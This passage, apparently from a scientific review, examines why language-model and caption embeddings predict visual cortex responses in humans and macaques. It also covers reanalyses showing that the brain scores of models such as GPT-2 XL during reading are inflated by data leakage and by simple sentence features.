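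The fitted encoding model can also predict responses to scenes described only in words. Doerig and colleagues wrote five sentences about people, such as "Some children playing", and five about places. The model predicted stronger responses to the people sentences in areas known to respond to faces and bodies, and to the place sentences in areas known to respond to places. A similar test picked out areas that respond to food. The researchers chose the sentences to be representative, without a formal procedure, and did not correct the maps of these predictions for the number of voxels tested. The maps show that the encoding model learned the areas' known preferences from the data.

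The mapping also works in reverse. Doerig and colleagues used the brain responses to a photograph to predict the embedding of its caption, then looked for the closest match among 3.1 million captions from another collection. The best matches were often good descriptions of the photograph. But people wrote those captions, so their grammar isn't evidence that the brain responses contain grammatical information.

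### Two reasons the match may be too good

MPNet had a particular advantage because it was fine-tuned on COCO captions. It never received images, but it learned to treat captions of the same photograph as equivalent. This training favours what different people's descriptions of a scene have in common over their individual wording. The captions of some NSD photographs may also have been in the training data. Doerig and colleagues got similar results with several other sentence encoders, but those may have had similar training.

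The memory task could also raise the score if participants silently captioned the photographs to remember them. Doerig and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis on data from people doing other tasks, but no dataset with a different task was as large as NSD. Silent captioning cannot be the whole explanation, because caption embeddings also predict responses in monkeys.

### Training an image network to produce caption embeddings

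If caption embeddings resemble responses in visual cortex, a network that learns to compute them from pixels might resemble visual cortex too. Doerig and colleagues trained a ten-layer network to turn photographs into MPNet embeddings of their captions. The network was recurrent, meaning later layers also send signals back to earlier ones. They trained ten copies, each from different random starting weights, on the roughly 48,000 COCO photographs that are not in NSD.

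They compared it with 13 networks that earlier studies had found to predict visual responses well. These included AlexNet, several ResNets and CLIP, with training sets from about a million to hundreds of millions of images. Comparing the new network with each of the 13 in the ventral, lateral and parietal regions gave 39 comparisons. The new network had a higher RSA score in all of them, and the difference was significant in 38.

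The figure of 48,000 images understates the information that went into the network. People wrote the captions, and MPNet was trained on a great deal of text before it turned those captions into targets. Doerig and colleagues leave open whether that text should count as training data. The comparison also used RSA on one late layer of each network, so it tested only how that layer was organised overall.

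A matched comparison gives clearer evidence about the training target. Doerig and colleagues trained networks to output either caption embeddings or COCO category labels, keeping the architecture, photographs and random seeds the same. The caption-trained networks matched a wide range of high-level visual areas better than the label-trained ones, and the result was the same with a ResNet-50. The COCO photographs do not seem to explain the advantage, because label-trained networks did no better when trained on COCO than when trained on EcoSet.

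This result is compatible with the SLIP comparisons, in which training on captions added little. Those studies compared training on captions with training to tell images apart, whereas Doerig and colleagues compared it with training on a list of object categories. An embedding of 768 numbers can hold more information than such a list, since it can reflect setting and activity as well as objects. The advantage of captions might come from this extra information rather than from language itself. Training a network on the same photographs to reproduce the embeddings of a good vision network trained without labels would help to separate these two explanations.

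The caption-trained image network also matched the brain better than the MPNet embeddings it had learned to produce, even though the layer compared with the brain had only 512 units. Doerig and colleagues suggest that this layer keeps some visual information that captions omit, such as where objects are. If so, high-level visual cortex would contain both the kind of information people put into captions and details they leave out.

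### Better captions and better embeddings

Bavaresco and colleagues varied the captions and the language models separately. For 906 NSD photographs, they compared one human-written COCO caption per photograph with captions from five vision-language models: LLaVA OneVision, Phi-4, Pixtral, Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo. They embedded each set of captions with five text-only language models. GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 were trained to predict the next word, and BERT to fill in missing words. Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding are text embedders, which developers train further on tasks such as search and judging whether two texts mean the same thing.

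The machine-written captions often gave higher encoding scores than the human ones. The table shows estimated scores with Qwen3 Embedding.

| Brain areas | One COCO caption | Best machine-written caption | Model that wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body areas | 0.34 | 0.37 | Qwen2.5-VL |
| Face areas | 0.29 | 0.31 | Pixtral |
| Place areas | 0.32 | 0.36 | Molmo |

The three models in the table wrote 28 to 37 words on average, compared with 11 for COCO, and used more adjectives. Length is not the only difference. Phi-4 also averaged 11 words, and its captions did marginally better than COCO's. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that fluency matters, and measured it by perplexity, which for a caption of N words is

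perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σᵢ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ]

Here P is the probability that a language model assigns to word wᵢ given the words before it. If every word has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. The average perplexity was 134 for COCO, 50 for Phi-4 and 13 for Molmo. But machine-written text is generally more predictable to language models, so perplexity may not measure how clearly a caption describes a photograph.

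When Bavaresco and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all five COCO captions, the human captions did about as well as single machine-written ones. People evidently notice the relevant content, but one hurried sentence may omit some of it. The machine-written captions also reflect image training indirectly, because a vision-language model selected and named the contents of each photograph.

The choice of language model affected encoding scores more consistently than the choice of caption. Across caption types, the two text embedders scored higher than BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. The best combinations of model and caption type scored nearly as high as image features from ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, whether those networks were trained with labels, with captions or with neither. With RSA, captions and image features did about equally well, but each accounted for less than half of the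 explainable variance in the similarity patterns.

RSA also showed an exception to the advantage of detailed captions. In place areas, with Qwen3 Embedding, most machine-written captions matched the brain less well than the COCO captions did. Extra detail may change which scenes have similar embeddings, making them a worse match for the scenes that evoke similar responses in place areas.

### Do captions work because they list objects?

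Caption writers usually mention people and settings, and the brain's face, body and place areas respond to the same things. A list of what is in the picture could therefore be enough to predict responses. This explains a large part of the language model's success, but more in some areas than in others.

EEG recordings of ten people who viewed pictures of single objects partly support the account. Adding a language model's embedding of the object's name to a vision network improved predictions of the recordings, and adding an embedding of a full description improved them more. The nouns and adjectives in the descriptions each helped on their own, but the verbs did not. Descriptions assigned to the wrong pictures did not help, so the gain came from the content of the correct descriptions rather than from the larger number of model inputs.

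Pictures of single objects show little action, so they are a poor test of whether verbs help predict brain responses. *Language model prediction of visual cortex responses to dynamic social scenes* (McMahon, Conwell and colleagues, 2024) used three-second films of people doing things, often together. In ventral visual cortex, the nouns in the films' captions predicted responses well on their own, but the verbs did not. In lateral visual cortex, nouns and verbs predicted responses about equally well, and removing the verbs lowered the prediction score more than removing the nouns. An inventory of objects therefore explains responses better in ventral areas than in lateral ones, where actions also matter.

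McMahon and colleagues also reported that language models predicted lateral visual cortex better than vision models did. A later paper from the same group, *Modeling dynamic social vision highlights gaps between deep learning and humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025), compared more than 350 image, video and language models on 250 such films, using brain responses from four people. It found, however, that language models predicted the lateral responses poorly and that video models did best there on average. Language models could predict these responses poorly yet better than still-image networks do, which would partly reconcile the two reports.

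The language models did better at predicting people's judgements of the films. Garcia and colleagues found that a language model best predicted every rating of actions, social interaction and emotion, such as whether the people were communicating. Image models best predicted spatial ratings, such as how far apart the people were. A caption can describe two people arguing, which may be enough to predict the rating, but it leaves out most of the movement that lateral visual areas respond to.

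Responses to still photographs also differ between ventral and lateral areas. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025) searched NSD for areas where different people's responses had the same similarity structure. Beyond early visual cortex, they found two main groups of these areas. In the group near the parahippocampal gyrus, responses ordered photographs from wide scenes to close views of objects. In the other group, on the side of the brain around areas for motion and bodies, responses mainly separated photographs with people or animals from those without.

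Image networks matched both the ventral and lateral groups. The 14 language models, all trained to predict the next word, matched mainly the lateral group, and on average they matched it better than the image networks did. In early and ventral areas, their RSA scores were close to zero or negative. A single dimension, roughly the presence of people or animals, accounted for much of what the lateral areas shared across participants. When Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla removed it, agreement between participants fell by 30% in the lateral group but only 4% in the ventral group. Captions nearly always mention people and animals, so the language models may match lateral areas largely because they capture this distinction.

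The language models also matched lateral areas from their first layer onwards, before they had done much to combine the words. Across models, the strength of the match at the first layer correlated at 0.97 with the strength it later reached. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla conclude that the match comes from something like a bag of concepts rather than from sentence structure. This fits the small effect of scrambling on MPNet.

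The near-zero scores in ventral areas seem to conflict with the results for MPNet. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla attribute the difference to training, because sentence encoders learn to group descriptions of similar scenes and next-word predictors do not. The encoding results of Bavaresco and colleagues support this explanation. With fitted weights, even GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 predicted most voxels in face, body and place areas better than chance. Next-word predictors therefore contain relevant information about the scene, but it has little influence on how similar their representations of different scenes are overall. Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding both started from general language models, so their further training may have made this existing information more prominent.

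### Do text and images reflect the same world?

A list of objects does not explain why a language model represents which objects and scenes belong together. One explanation is that text and photographs both reflect the same world. Boats appear with water in photographs because that is where boats are, and people write about boats and water together for the same reason. A network trained on text and a visual system exposed to scenes could then arrive at similar groupings without exchanging any information. Conwell and colleagues favour this explanation, partly because caption embeddings also predict brain responses in monkeys.

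Human judgements can test, without a neural network, whether people organise pictures and captions similarly. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, asked 63 people to arrange 100 NSD photographs on a screen, placing similar ones close together. In a separate session, the same people arranged 100 captions of those photographs. When averaged over participants, the distances between photographs and the distances between captions correlated at 0.781. Between individuals, the average correlation was only 0.161, because each person's arrangement contains a lot of noise and personal variation.

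Simkova and colleagues then used the arrangements to predict the similarity of brain responses in the eight NSD participants. The highest correlation anywhere in the brain was 0.363 for arrangements of photographs and 0.353 for arrangements of captions, and the two peaked in much the same visual areas. Caption arrangements still predicted brain responses when the researchers used only those made by people who had not yet seen the photographs, so reading a short description is evidently enough to recover much of the similarity structure in visual cortex.

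Simkova and colleagues acknowledge that these readers had a lifetime of visual experience and may have pictured the scenes, but argue that imagery cannot be the whole explanation, because MPNet shows a similar pattern without any visual input. The choice of photographs also favoured agreement, because NSD's developers had selected these 100 to cover as wide a range of caption embeddings as possible. Judgements of pictures and captions agree more easily when the photographs differ greatly in meaning than they would for 100 photographs of kitchens.

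The idea of a common source also implies that a vision network should be able to predict how language areas respond to sentences if it receives pictures of what the sentences describe. *Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning* (2025) reports that when Swin, a vision-only network, received pictures of content words such as "boy" and "pancakes", its embeddings predicted responses in language cortex nearly as well as embeddings from language models did. Converting the words into pictures had already selected the relevant content, as the caption writer does in the usual design, so the result depends on both the pictures and the network.

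A shared source should help only with regularities that appear in both text and images. Conwell and colleagues cite work in which language models predicted responses in visual cortex well from descriptions of what a picture shows, but not from descriptions of events or more abstract properties. The weak results for social films are consistent with this limit.

### Does visual cortex have a language-like format?

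Doerig and colleagues propose that the brain turns visual input into a format that resembles language-model embeddings, which they suggest could help different brain systems exchange information. This claim goes beyond saying that captions and visual responses share some content. They say explicitly that their results do not imply that visual representations have syntax or recursion, the ability to place one phrase inside another. The results show that visual cortex and sentence encoders group scenes in similar ways, but this could also happen because both reflect the same things in the world.

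Comparing the layers of language models gives limited evidence that sentence structure helps predict brain responses. Bavaresco and colleagues estimated how many independent directions the embeddings occupy at each layer of the two text embedders. Earlier research links a peak in this number to the point where a model begins to represent abstract syntax and meaning. The embeddings predicted brain responses best shortly after the last such peak, and the researchers conclude that both syntax and meaning help. But the two become available at about the same depth, so the position of the best layer cannot show which of them improves the prediction. The results with scrambled captions suggest that it is mostly meaning.

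Some of the caption-like information in visual cortex may also come from elsewhere in the brain. Chen and colleagues found signs of input from language-related areas in their stroke patients, and the EEG recordings are compatible with such input. The vision network predicted those recordings most accurately about 110 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and the language model did so at about 365 milliseconds. After the researchers removed what the vision network could predict, the language model's contribution peaked first at around 200 milliseconds, near the back and sides of the head, and then again later, when it extended towards the front.

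This order would be expected if the brain first analyses what a picture looks like and then what it shows, but it does not show whether visual cortex does the second step itself. By 365 milliseconds, signals could have reached other areas and returned, and a person could have begun to put the picture into words. EEG also gives only a rough location for the source of a signal. Recordings from inside the visual cortex of animals that have no words can at least rule out verbal description as the explanation.

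## Do the results hold in monkeys and in single neurons?

Text-only language models predict responses in the visual cortex of macaques, which have no language. So the effect does not require a brain that uses words, though language could still add to it in humans. Recordings from single neurons also raise the concern that averaging many neurons into one voxel can make caption embeddings look more similar to visual cortex responses than they are.

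### An animal without language

Conwell and colleagues call their argument the "monkey razor". If CLIP and text-only language models predict human visual cortex because language has reshaped human vision, the same models should fail, or do much worse, at predicting visual cortex in monkeys, which have no language. If they succeed in monkeys too, the explanation has to be something that humans and monkeys share.

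Six macaques viewed the same 1,000 NSD photographs as the four human participants. Five monkeys had electrodes in IT cortex and one had them in V1, which gave 394 recording sites in IT and 34 in V1. Each site was multi-unit, meaning it pooled the spikes of several neurons near the electrode. The researchers tested the same 39 models on both species and fitted the same kind of encoding model to voxels and electrode sites.

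| Brain area | Vision-only | Language-supervised | Text-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Monkey IT | 0.441 | 0.415 | 0.338 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Monkey V1 (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.107 |

The monkeys show the same overall pattern as the people. Language models predict V1 much less well than IT, and training on captions gives vision networks no clear advantage. Models that ranked high for one species also tended to rank high for the other, with a rank correlation of 0.53 for vision models and 0.64 for language models. Since monkeys don't have language, resembling how people process language is probably not what makes some language models better than others at predicting human visual cortex.

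The result is more striking because the monkeys have limited visual experience. A laboratory macaque has presumably never seen a pizza or a bus, yet embeddings of captions that mention them help predict its responses. Since the animal cannot know what most of the objects are, the match must depend largely on visual properties that tend to go with the words.

### Could language still add something in humans?

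The monkey result shows that the effect doesn't require the viewer to have language. Language could still contribute to it in humans, because two species can show the same effect for partly different reasons, and the effect can be larger in one of them.

The language models did, however, come closer to the vision-only networks in humans than in monkeys. Their mean score was 91% of the vision-only networks' score in human high-level cortex, but 77% in monkey IT. These ratios are a fairer comparison than the raw scores, because noise in the recordings lowers both scores by about the same factor. Language in humans could account for the difference.

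However, the ratio also differs in early visual cortex, where it was 31% in the monkey and 53% in humans. Language is a less likely cause there, so some of the difference probably comes from the measurements. This comparison is rough, because the human region extends beyond V1 and the monkey data come from 34 sites in one animal. The averages for IT are also uncertain. The 95% interval for language models runs from 0.265 to 0.420, and it reflects only variation between models.

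Conwell and colleagues used variance partitioning to test more directly whether the human responses contain something the monkey responses lack. They predicted the human responses from three sets of features: the monkey IT recordings, the best vision-only network (a ResNet-50 trained with DINO) and the best language model (a sentence encoder based on MPNet). They then swapped the species, predicting the monkey responses with the human recordings as one of the three sets.

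| Features that account for the variance | Share in human responses | Share in monkey IT responses |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 46.6% | 38.2% |
| Other species and vision network | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| Other species and language model | 12.1% | 25.4% |
| Vision network and language model | about 0% | 13.1% |
| Vision network alone | 18.4% | 11.8% |
| Language model alone | 14.6% | about 0% |
| Other species alone | about 0% | about 0% |

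In the human responses, 67% of the explained variance (the first three rows combined) was shared with monkeys and at least one model. Conwell and colleagues reason that if language accounted for the difference between the species, the language model should explain more of the remaining, uniquely human variance than the vision network does, but it explained slightly less.

That test is too strict. The vision network could have a large unique share for reasons unrelated to language, such as details that the monkey electrodes missed, without making the language model's 14.6% any less real. In the monkey responses, the language model's unique share was about zero. This difference would be expected if the human brain adds something that the monkey brain lacks, but it could also come from the difference in coverage. The human recordings covered almost 30,000 voxels and the monkey recordings 394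 sites, so the human data were more likely to include responses that the language model could predict.

The language model's unique share was highest in anterior and lateral areas, particularly the extrastriate body area, and the same two interpretations apply here. Conwell and colleagues suggest that some of what these areas represent may be unique to humans. But the monkey electrodes were in central and anterior IT, so the monkey data may have had no good counterpart to the lateral areas.

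### Different recordings, different viewing

Several other differences could affect the comparison. People saw each photograph for three seconds while doing a memory task. Monkeys saw it for 150 milliseconds and were rewarded for keeping their eyes on a point. The main monkey analysis counted spikes only in the first 150 milliseconds, whereas the fMRI signal adds up several seconds of activity. If language areas send signals back to visual cortex, as Chen and colleagues' results from stroke patients suggest, the fMRI signal would include that feedback.

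For two of the monkeys, Conwell and colleagues also tracked the models' prediction scores over the first 500 milliseconds. The scores of vision and language models rose and fell almost exactly together, with correlations of 0.995 and 0.997 between their time courses. By contrast, in the human EEG recordings described earlier, the language model's predictions peaked about a quarter of a second after the vision network's. Monkeys may lack the later stage of processing that produces this delay, or the experiment may have cut that stage short, because only 167 milliseconds separated one picture from the next.

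Behaviour gives clearer signs of a difference between the species. In *How monkeys carve up the visual world* (Wang, 2026), three monkeys learned to sort pictures by more than ten hidden rules. They applied rules such as animate versus inanimate and indoor versus outdoor to new pictures, but could not do so with Eastern versus Western cultural objects, which people sorted easily. Across all the tasks, the monkeys' choices most resembled those of networks trained on images alone, while human choices were closer to those of networks trained to match images with language.

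This fits the finding that captions help networks predict human ratings without improving their predictions of brain responses. People may use knowledge gained through language when sorting pictures, without that knowledge changing how visual cortex responds to them. People also differ from laboratory monkeys in more than language. Someone who has handled chopsticks and forks, for example, could learn the cultural rule partly from that experience.

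### What a voxel average hides

Monkey electrodes and human voxels also differ in how many neurons they pool, and pooling can change which network scores best. For example, 100 neighbouring neurons might all respond more to animals than to other things, with this shared preference accounting for 20% of the variance in each neuron's responses across pictures. The other 80% might depend on visual details, such as a particular curve or texture, that differ from neuron to neuron. A caption embedding that captures only "animal" could then explain at most 20% of any one neuron's variance.

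A voxel roughly averages the responses of the 100 neurons. Averaging leaves the variance of the common preference at 0.2. The details are independent, so averaging divides their variance by 100, from 0.8 to 0.008. The same caption embedding can now explain 0.2/0.208, or 96%, of the variance. Real neighbours share some of their visual details, so the actual effect is probably smaller. It would still favour language models in fMRI, and it would be weaker at a multi-unit site, which pools only a few neurons. This may be one reason why language models come closer to matching vision networks in human voxels than at monkey electrodes.

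Averaging can also make a voxel match a network unit that corresponds to no single neuron. Suppose half the neurons in a voxel respond only to faces and the other half only to hands. The voxel responds to both, so a network unit that responds equally to faces and hands would match it perfectly. Over four pictures (a face, a hand, a bus and a beach), the unit's correlation with either kind of neuron would be only 0.58.

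Single-neuron recordings allow researchers to test whether one unit matches one neuron, but an ordinary encoding score does not test this because it combines thousands of units. In Conwell and colleagues' study, the random projection mixed the units together before the regression, so the fitted weights did not correspond to individual units. A direct test would find the unit that correlates best with a neuron on one set of pictures, then check that same unit on new pictures. The new pictures are needed because the best of many thousands of units will always match the first set partly by luck.

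### Describing monkey neurons in words

If captions predict visual cortex because words describe what its neurons respond to, we should be able to describe single neurons in words. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, tried this for 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons in macaques. They used a "digital twin" of each neuron, a network fitted to the neuron's recorded spikes that predicts its response to any picture. The V4 twins are standard encoding models, which apply fitted linear weights to the output of one layer of a pretrained ResNet-50.

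The procedure had four steps.

1. The twin predicted the neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and the researchers kept the 15 with the strongest predictions and the 15 with the weakest.
2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a vision-language model, wrote a detailed description of each photograph. It then used only these descriptions to write a short account of what excites the neuron and what suppresses it. One V4 neuron, for example, seemed to prefer a high-contrast shape like an eye.
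3. An image generator, Imagen 4.0, made new pictures from that account. The researchers shifted, rotated and rescaled each one to get the most extreme predicted response.
4. They checked whether the best new picture gave a predicted response more extreme than those to 95% of ordinary photographs.

As a control, they made the same adjustments to random photographs. They tested suppression only in neurons active enough at rest for a drop to be visible.

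| Area and test | Neurons passing, pictures made from the description | Neurons passing, random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, excitation | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, suppression | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, excitation | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppression | 56.6% | 23.5% |

A few sentences are evidently enough to specify a picture that the twin predicts will strongly excite almost any of these neurons, but they don't necessarily capture everything the neuron responds to. For example, the pictures generated for the neuron that preferred eye-like shapes did not fully reflect its indifference to background colour.

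The success rate also applies only to neurons that the twins predicted well. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports recordings from 394 V4 neurons in two monkeys, of which 205 passed the threshold for prediction accuracy. The 197 or so that passed the excitation test are therefore half of the V4 neurons recorded. The others may respond to things that are harder to put into words, or their recordings may have been noisier.

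A more basic limitation is that the researchers used the twin both to choose the photographs and to evaluate the new pictures, and never showed the new pictures to a monkey. If the twin wrongly predicts that a neuron responds strongly to eyes, the description will mention eyes and the test will confirm it. Lad and colleagues also warn that the photographs, the training images for the twin's ResNet-50 and probably much of the training data for Gemini and Imagen come from similar collections, so the models may emphasize the same features even if those features matter little to the neuron. The comparison with random photographs used the same twin, so it shows that the descriptions contain information specific to each neuron's twin, but only new recordings can show how much of that information is true of the neuron.

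A difference in the text probably explains why the V1 result seems to contradict the poor scores of language models in early visual cortex. COCO captions name objects and actions, while Lad and colleagues asked Gemini for exact shades, textures, positions and orientations. The resulting descriptions of V1 neurons mention tilted edges and fine or coarse patterns. A language model's low score in V1 therefore reflects what the captions leave out at least as much as what the model can represent.

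Lad and colleagues also used RSA to test whether neurons that respond alike prefer photographs with similar embeddings. Embeddings from the vision-only network DINOv3 matched the neural similarities better than caption embeddings did, at 0.52 against 0.36 in V4 and 0.62 against 0.51 in V1, so even detailed text misses some of what organises these neurons. Replacing the full captions with the short accounts left the match at 0.36 in V4 but lowered it to 0.23 in V1, where small visual details presumably matter more.

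Single-neuron recordings also show suppression, which voxels obscure. Many V1 and V4 neurons fire steadily at rest, increase their firing for one feature and reduce it for another. In a voxel, one neuron's decrease can cancel another's increase. Suppression also limits which network units can match these neurons, because a unit that outputs zero for most pictures can match the increases but not the decreases.

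### Single neurons in people

Recordings from single human neurons are rare and come from patients whose doctors implant electrodes for medical reasons. The electrodes are seldom in the visual areas that most NSD studies examine. In *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features*, Wang, Brunner and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,770 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus, which are involved in emotion and memory, while 15 patients viewed photographs of objects. They used RSA to compare each neuron's responses with the vision network ResNet-101 and with SGPT, a text-only language model built for search.

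For 500 ImageNet photographs, 12 neurons (10.2% of those analyzed) matched the language model's similarities. For a second set, from COCO, five neurons (9.4%) did. About 5% would match by chance. These percentages imply that the tests included only about 118 and 53 neurons, so the evidence for language-model features in single neurons comes from 17 cells, of which eight or nine could be false positives. The ImageNet photographs also came from 50 categories, with ten pictures in each. A neuron that responds to a single category would partly match any features that group pictures by category, whether or not those features came from text.

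The same study has firmer evidence from electrodes that record the combined activity of nearby neurons. Of 462 sites in ventral temporal cortex that responded to pictures, 63 matched the vision network and 51 matched the language model, and the two groups overlapped no more than chance would predict. In fMRI, by contrast, vision and language models explain much of the same variance. Wang and colleagues conclude that distinct groups of neurons represent visual and semantic features. But chance-level overlap supports only the weaker conclusion that knowing whether a site matches one model is little help in predicting whether it matches the other. The test probably also missed many matching sites, since a fitted linear regression found visual features at 34% of sites and semantic features at 28%.

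Some human neurons respond to both a picture and its name. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 neurons that each responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, 86 of which also responded to the written name of the picture's subject. A voxel that responds to a picture and its name could contain separate neurons for each, so only single-cell recordings can establish that the same neuron responds to both. Lad and colleagues point out that CLIP contains units that respond to the same concept in a photograph, a drawing or a piece of text. Testing these units and the neurons on the same pictures and names would show whether they generalise in the same way. But the recorded neurons are in the hippocampus, the amygdala and the neighbouring parahippocampal cortex, so they do not show that visual cortex itself combines pictures with words.

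In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) recorded 287 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of 13 people who listened to sentences during brain surgery. They represented each word by a standard embedding of 300 numbers, based on the contexts in which the word occurs in text, and grouped the embeddings into nine kinds of meaning, such as food, animals and actions. Forty-eight neurons responded selectively to at least one kind. In the larger group of participants, 16 of the 19 selective neurons responded to only one kind. Using all 48 neurons, the researchers could identify a new word's kind of meaning 36% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

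The embeddings captured only a little of how individual neurons responded. Across pairs of words, the distance between embeddings correlated at 0.17 with the difference in firing. One reason may be that the neurons' responses depended on the sentence. When the participants heard the same words in random order, an index of the neurons' selectivity fell from 0.34 to 0.19. The embeddings could not reflect that change, because they give a word such as "rose" the same embedding whether it means the flower or the past tense of "rise". A language model that processes the whole sentence gives the two meanings different embeddings, so it might predict these neurons better.

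## What does brain prediction show about language models during reading and listening?

Language models predict brain activity during reading and listening, and for several years the leading explanation was that models and brains both predict the next word. But in the datasets behind the best-known version of that claim, most of what a language model predicts can also be predicted from the length and position of each sentence and the meanings of its individual words. The link between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it predicts brain activity is more robust in larger datasets of people listening to stories. Training models on images as well as text has made little difference to how well they predict brain activity overall.

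### Layers, context and an altered BERT

In 2019, Toneva and Wehbe used brain recordings to interpret four language models, including ELMo, BERT and Transformer-XL. They compared the models' layers and varied how much preceding text each model received. With longer text, the middle layers predicted the readers' brain activity best. Transformer-XL was the only model whose predictions kept improving as the text got longer. Its designers had built it to carry information over long passages, so the brain predictions matched a known difference between the models.

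Toneva and Wehbe then used the brain data to change a model. In each layer of BERT, a mechanism called attention sets how much each word's embedding draws on every other word. They replaced the learned attention with equal weights for all words, one layer at a time. This improved the brain predictions when the layer was early in the network and worsened them when it was late. The versions with altered early layers also did better than the original on tests of grammar, such as whether a verb should be singular or plural when other words separate it from its subject.

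So a brain score was used to find a change that helped, but this doesn't show that the model improved because it became more like a brain. Equal attention changes many things in a layer and might help with grammar for reasons unrelated to the recordings.

### Does next-word prediction explain the fit?

The claim that brain prediction shows something about language models reached its high point in 2021 with *The neural architecture of language*, by Schrimpf and colleagues, which tested 43 models on three datasets. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) later reanalysed those datasets in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*.

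| Dataset | Participants | What they did | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | 10 | Read 168 short passages, one sentence at a time | fMRI |
| Fedorenko | 5 | Read 52 sentences of eight words, one word at a time | Electrodes on the brain's surface |
| Blank | 5 | Listened to eight stories | fMRI |

GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word, predicted brain responses best. In one dataset it accounted for all the explainable variance. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain responses better, and Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction shapes how people understand language. Untrained models with random weights also scored surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as a sign that the transformer architecture itself is somewhat brain-like.

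Antonello and Huth offered a different reading in *Predictive coding or just feature discovery?* (2024). To predict the next word in all kinds of text, a model has to keep track of features such as topic, grammar and word meaning. Those features are useful for almost any language task, so a brain could share them without predicting words. In their analyses, the ability to predict upcoming words was neither the only nor the best explanation of which representations fitted the brain. Within a single model, the layers that were best at predicting the next word were not the ones that best predicted brain activity, as they should have been if the model and the brain matched because both predict words.

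It is doubtful that the scores for the three datasets in the table reflect language, although both sides of this argument assume they do.

### How neighbouring sentences leak into the test

Brain signals recorded close together in time tend to be similar, a property called autocorrelation. Some of this similarity is unrelated to the text, because the blood signal changes slowly and a reader's alertness drifts. Schrimpf and colleagues, and several later studies of the same data, assigned individual sentences to the training and test sets at random, so the training set could include a test sentence's neighbours from the same passage. A contiguous split prevents this by holding out whole passages or stories.

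To measure the damage, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, built a control model that contains no language. It has one feature per sentence, blurred so that neighbours in the same passage overlap and sentences in different passages have nothing in common. With two passages of three sentences each, the first passage might look like this:

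- sentence 1: (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- sentence 2: (0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0, 0)
- sentence 3: (0, 0.2, 0.8, 0, 0, 0)

The second passage uses only the last three features. Suppose a voxel's response is one unit above average for sentences 1 and 3, which are in the training set. The smallest weights that reproduce those two responses predict 0.78 units above average for sentence 2, a prediction based only on the responses to its neighbours. If the whole first passage is in the test set instead, its features were zero throughout training, so they get no weight and the model makes the same prediction for all three sentences.

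With shuffled splits, this control predicted the Pereira responses better than GPT-2 XL did. It also accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one of the two Pereira experiments and 63% in the other. With contiguous splits, the control scores zero by design. Hadidi and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL's scores also fell but stayed significantly above zero in all three datasets.

Besides inflating the scores, the shuffled splits made the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL look best, whereas the middle layers did best with contiguous splits. Across layers, the two sets of scores had correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 in the two Pereira experiments. A researcher using these scores to study what different layers represent would have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from the same recordings, depending on the split. The reversal did not occur in the Fedorenko data, probably because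 electrical recordings are less autocorrelated than fMRI. The correlations for those data were between 0.52 and 0.61 in the 2026 reanalysis.

Some of what the control predicts may still be related to language. Sentences in one passage share a topic, so the brain may respond to them similarly partly because their meanings are similar. A shuffled split cannot separate the two causes. This is less of a problem in experiments that show photographs in random order, because neighbouring pictures have no more in common than any others.

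### Sentence length and position

Contiguous splits remove the leak but don't rule out other simple explanations. Feghhi and colleagues predicted the responses in the Pereira data from the number of words in each sentence and its position in the passage. These two properties accounted for 98% of the variance explained by an untrained GPT-2 XL in one experiment and all of it in the other.

Even an untrained network's embeddings can reflect a sentence's position and length. GPT-2 adds a list of numbers to each word based on its position in the text, so sentences at the same place in different passages get similar embeddings even when all the weights are random. The embeddings also reflect length because a function inside each layer produces outputs that are positive on average. Feghhi and colleagues added up the embeddings of a sentence's words, so longer sentences had larger totals. The good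 scores of untrained models are therefore poor evidence that the transformer architecture is brain-like.

For the trained model, they measured how much of its success simpler features could account for:

share accounted for = 1 − (R²(simple + model) − R²(simple)) / R²(model)

If GPT-2 XL explains 3% of the variance, the simple features explain 2.5%, and both together explain 3.1%, the model adds 0.6 percentage points. That is a fifth of the model's 3%, so the simple features account for the other 80%. Feghhi and colleagues added features in order of complexity, starting with length and position. They then added static word embeddings, which represent a word the same way in every sentence.

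| Features | Share accounted for, first experiment | Share accounted for, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Plus static word embeddings | 81% | 90% |
| Plus embeddings for each sense of a word | 86% | 93% |
| Plus sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

The first two rows involve almost no processing of words in context, which is the main way GPT-2 differs from older models. The total is also small, since GPT-2 XL alone explained between 3% and 4% of the variance in these voxels.

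The other two datasets gave similar results. In the Fedorenko recordings, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82% of what GPT-2 XL explained. In the Blank stories, Hadidi and colleagues found that word rate and a signal that rises at the start of each story accounted for nearly all of what the model explained.

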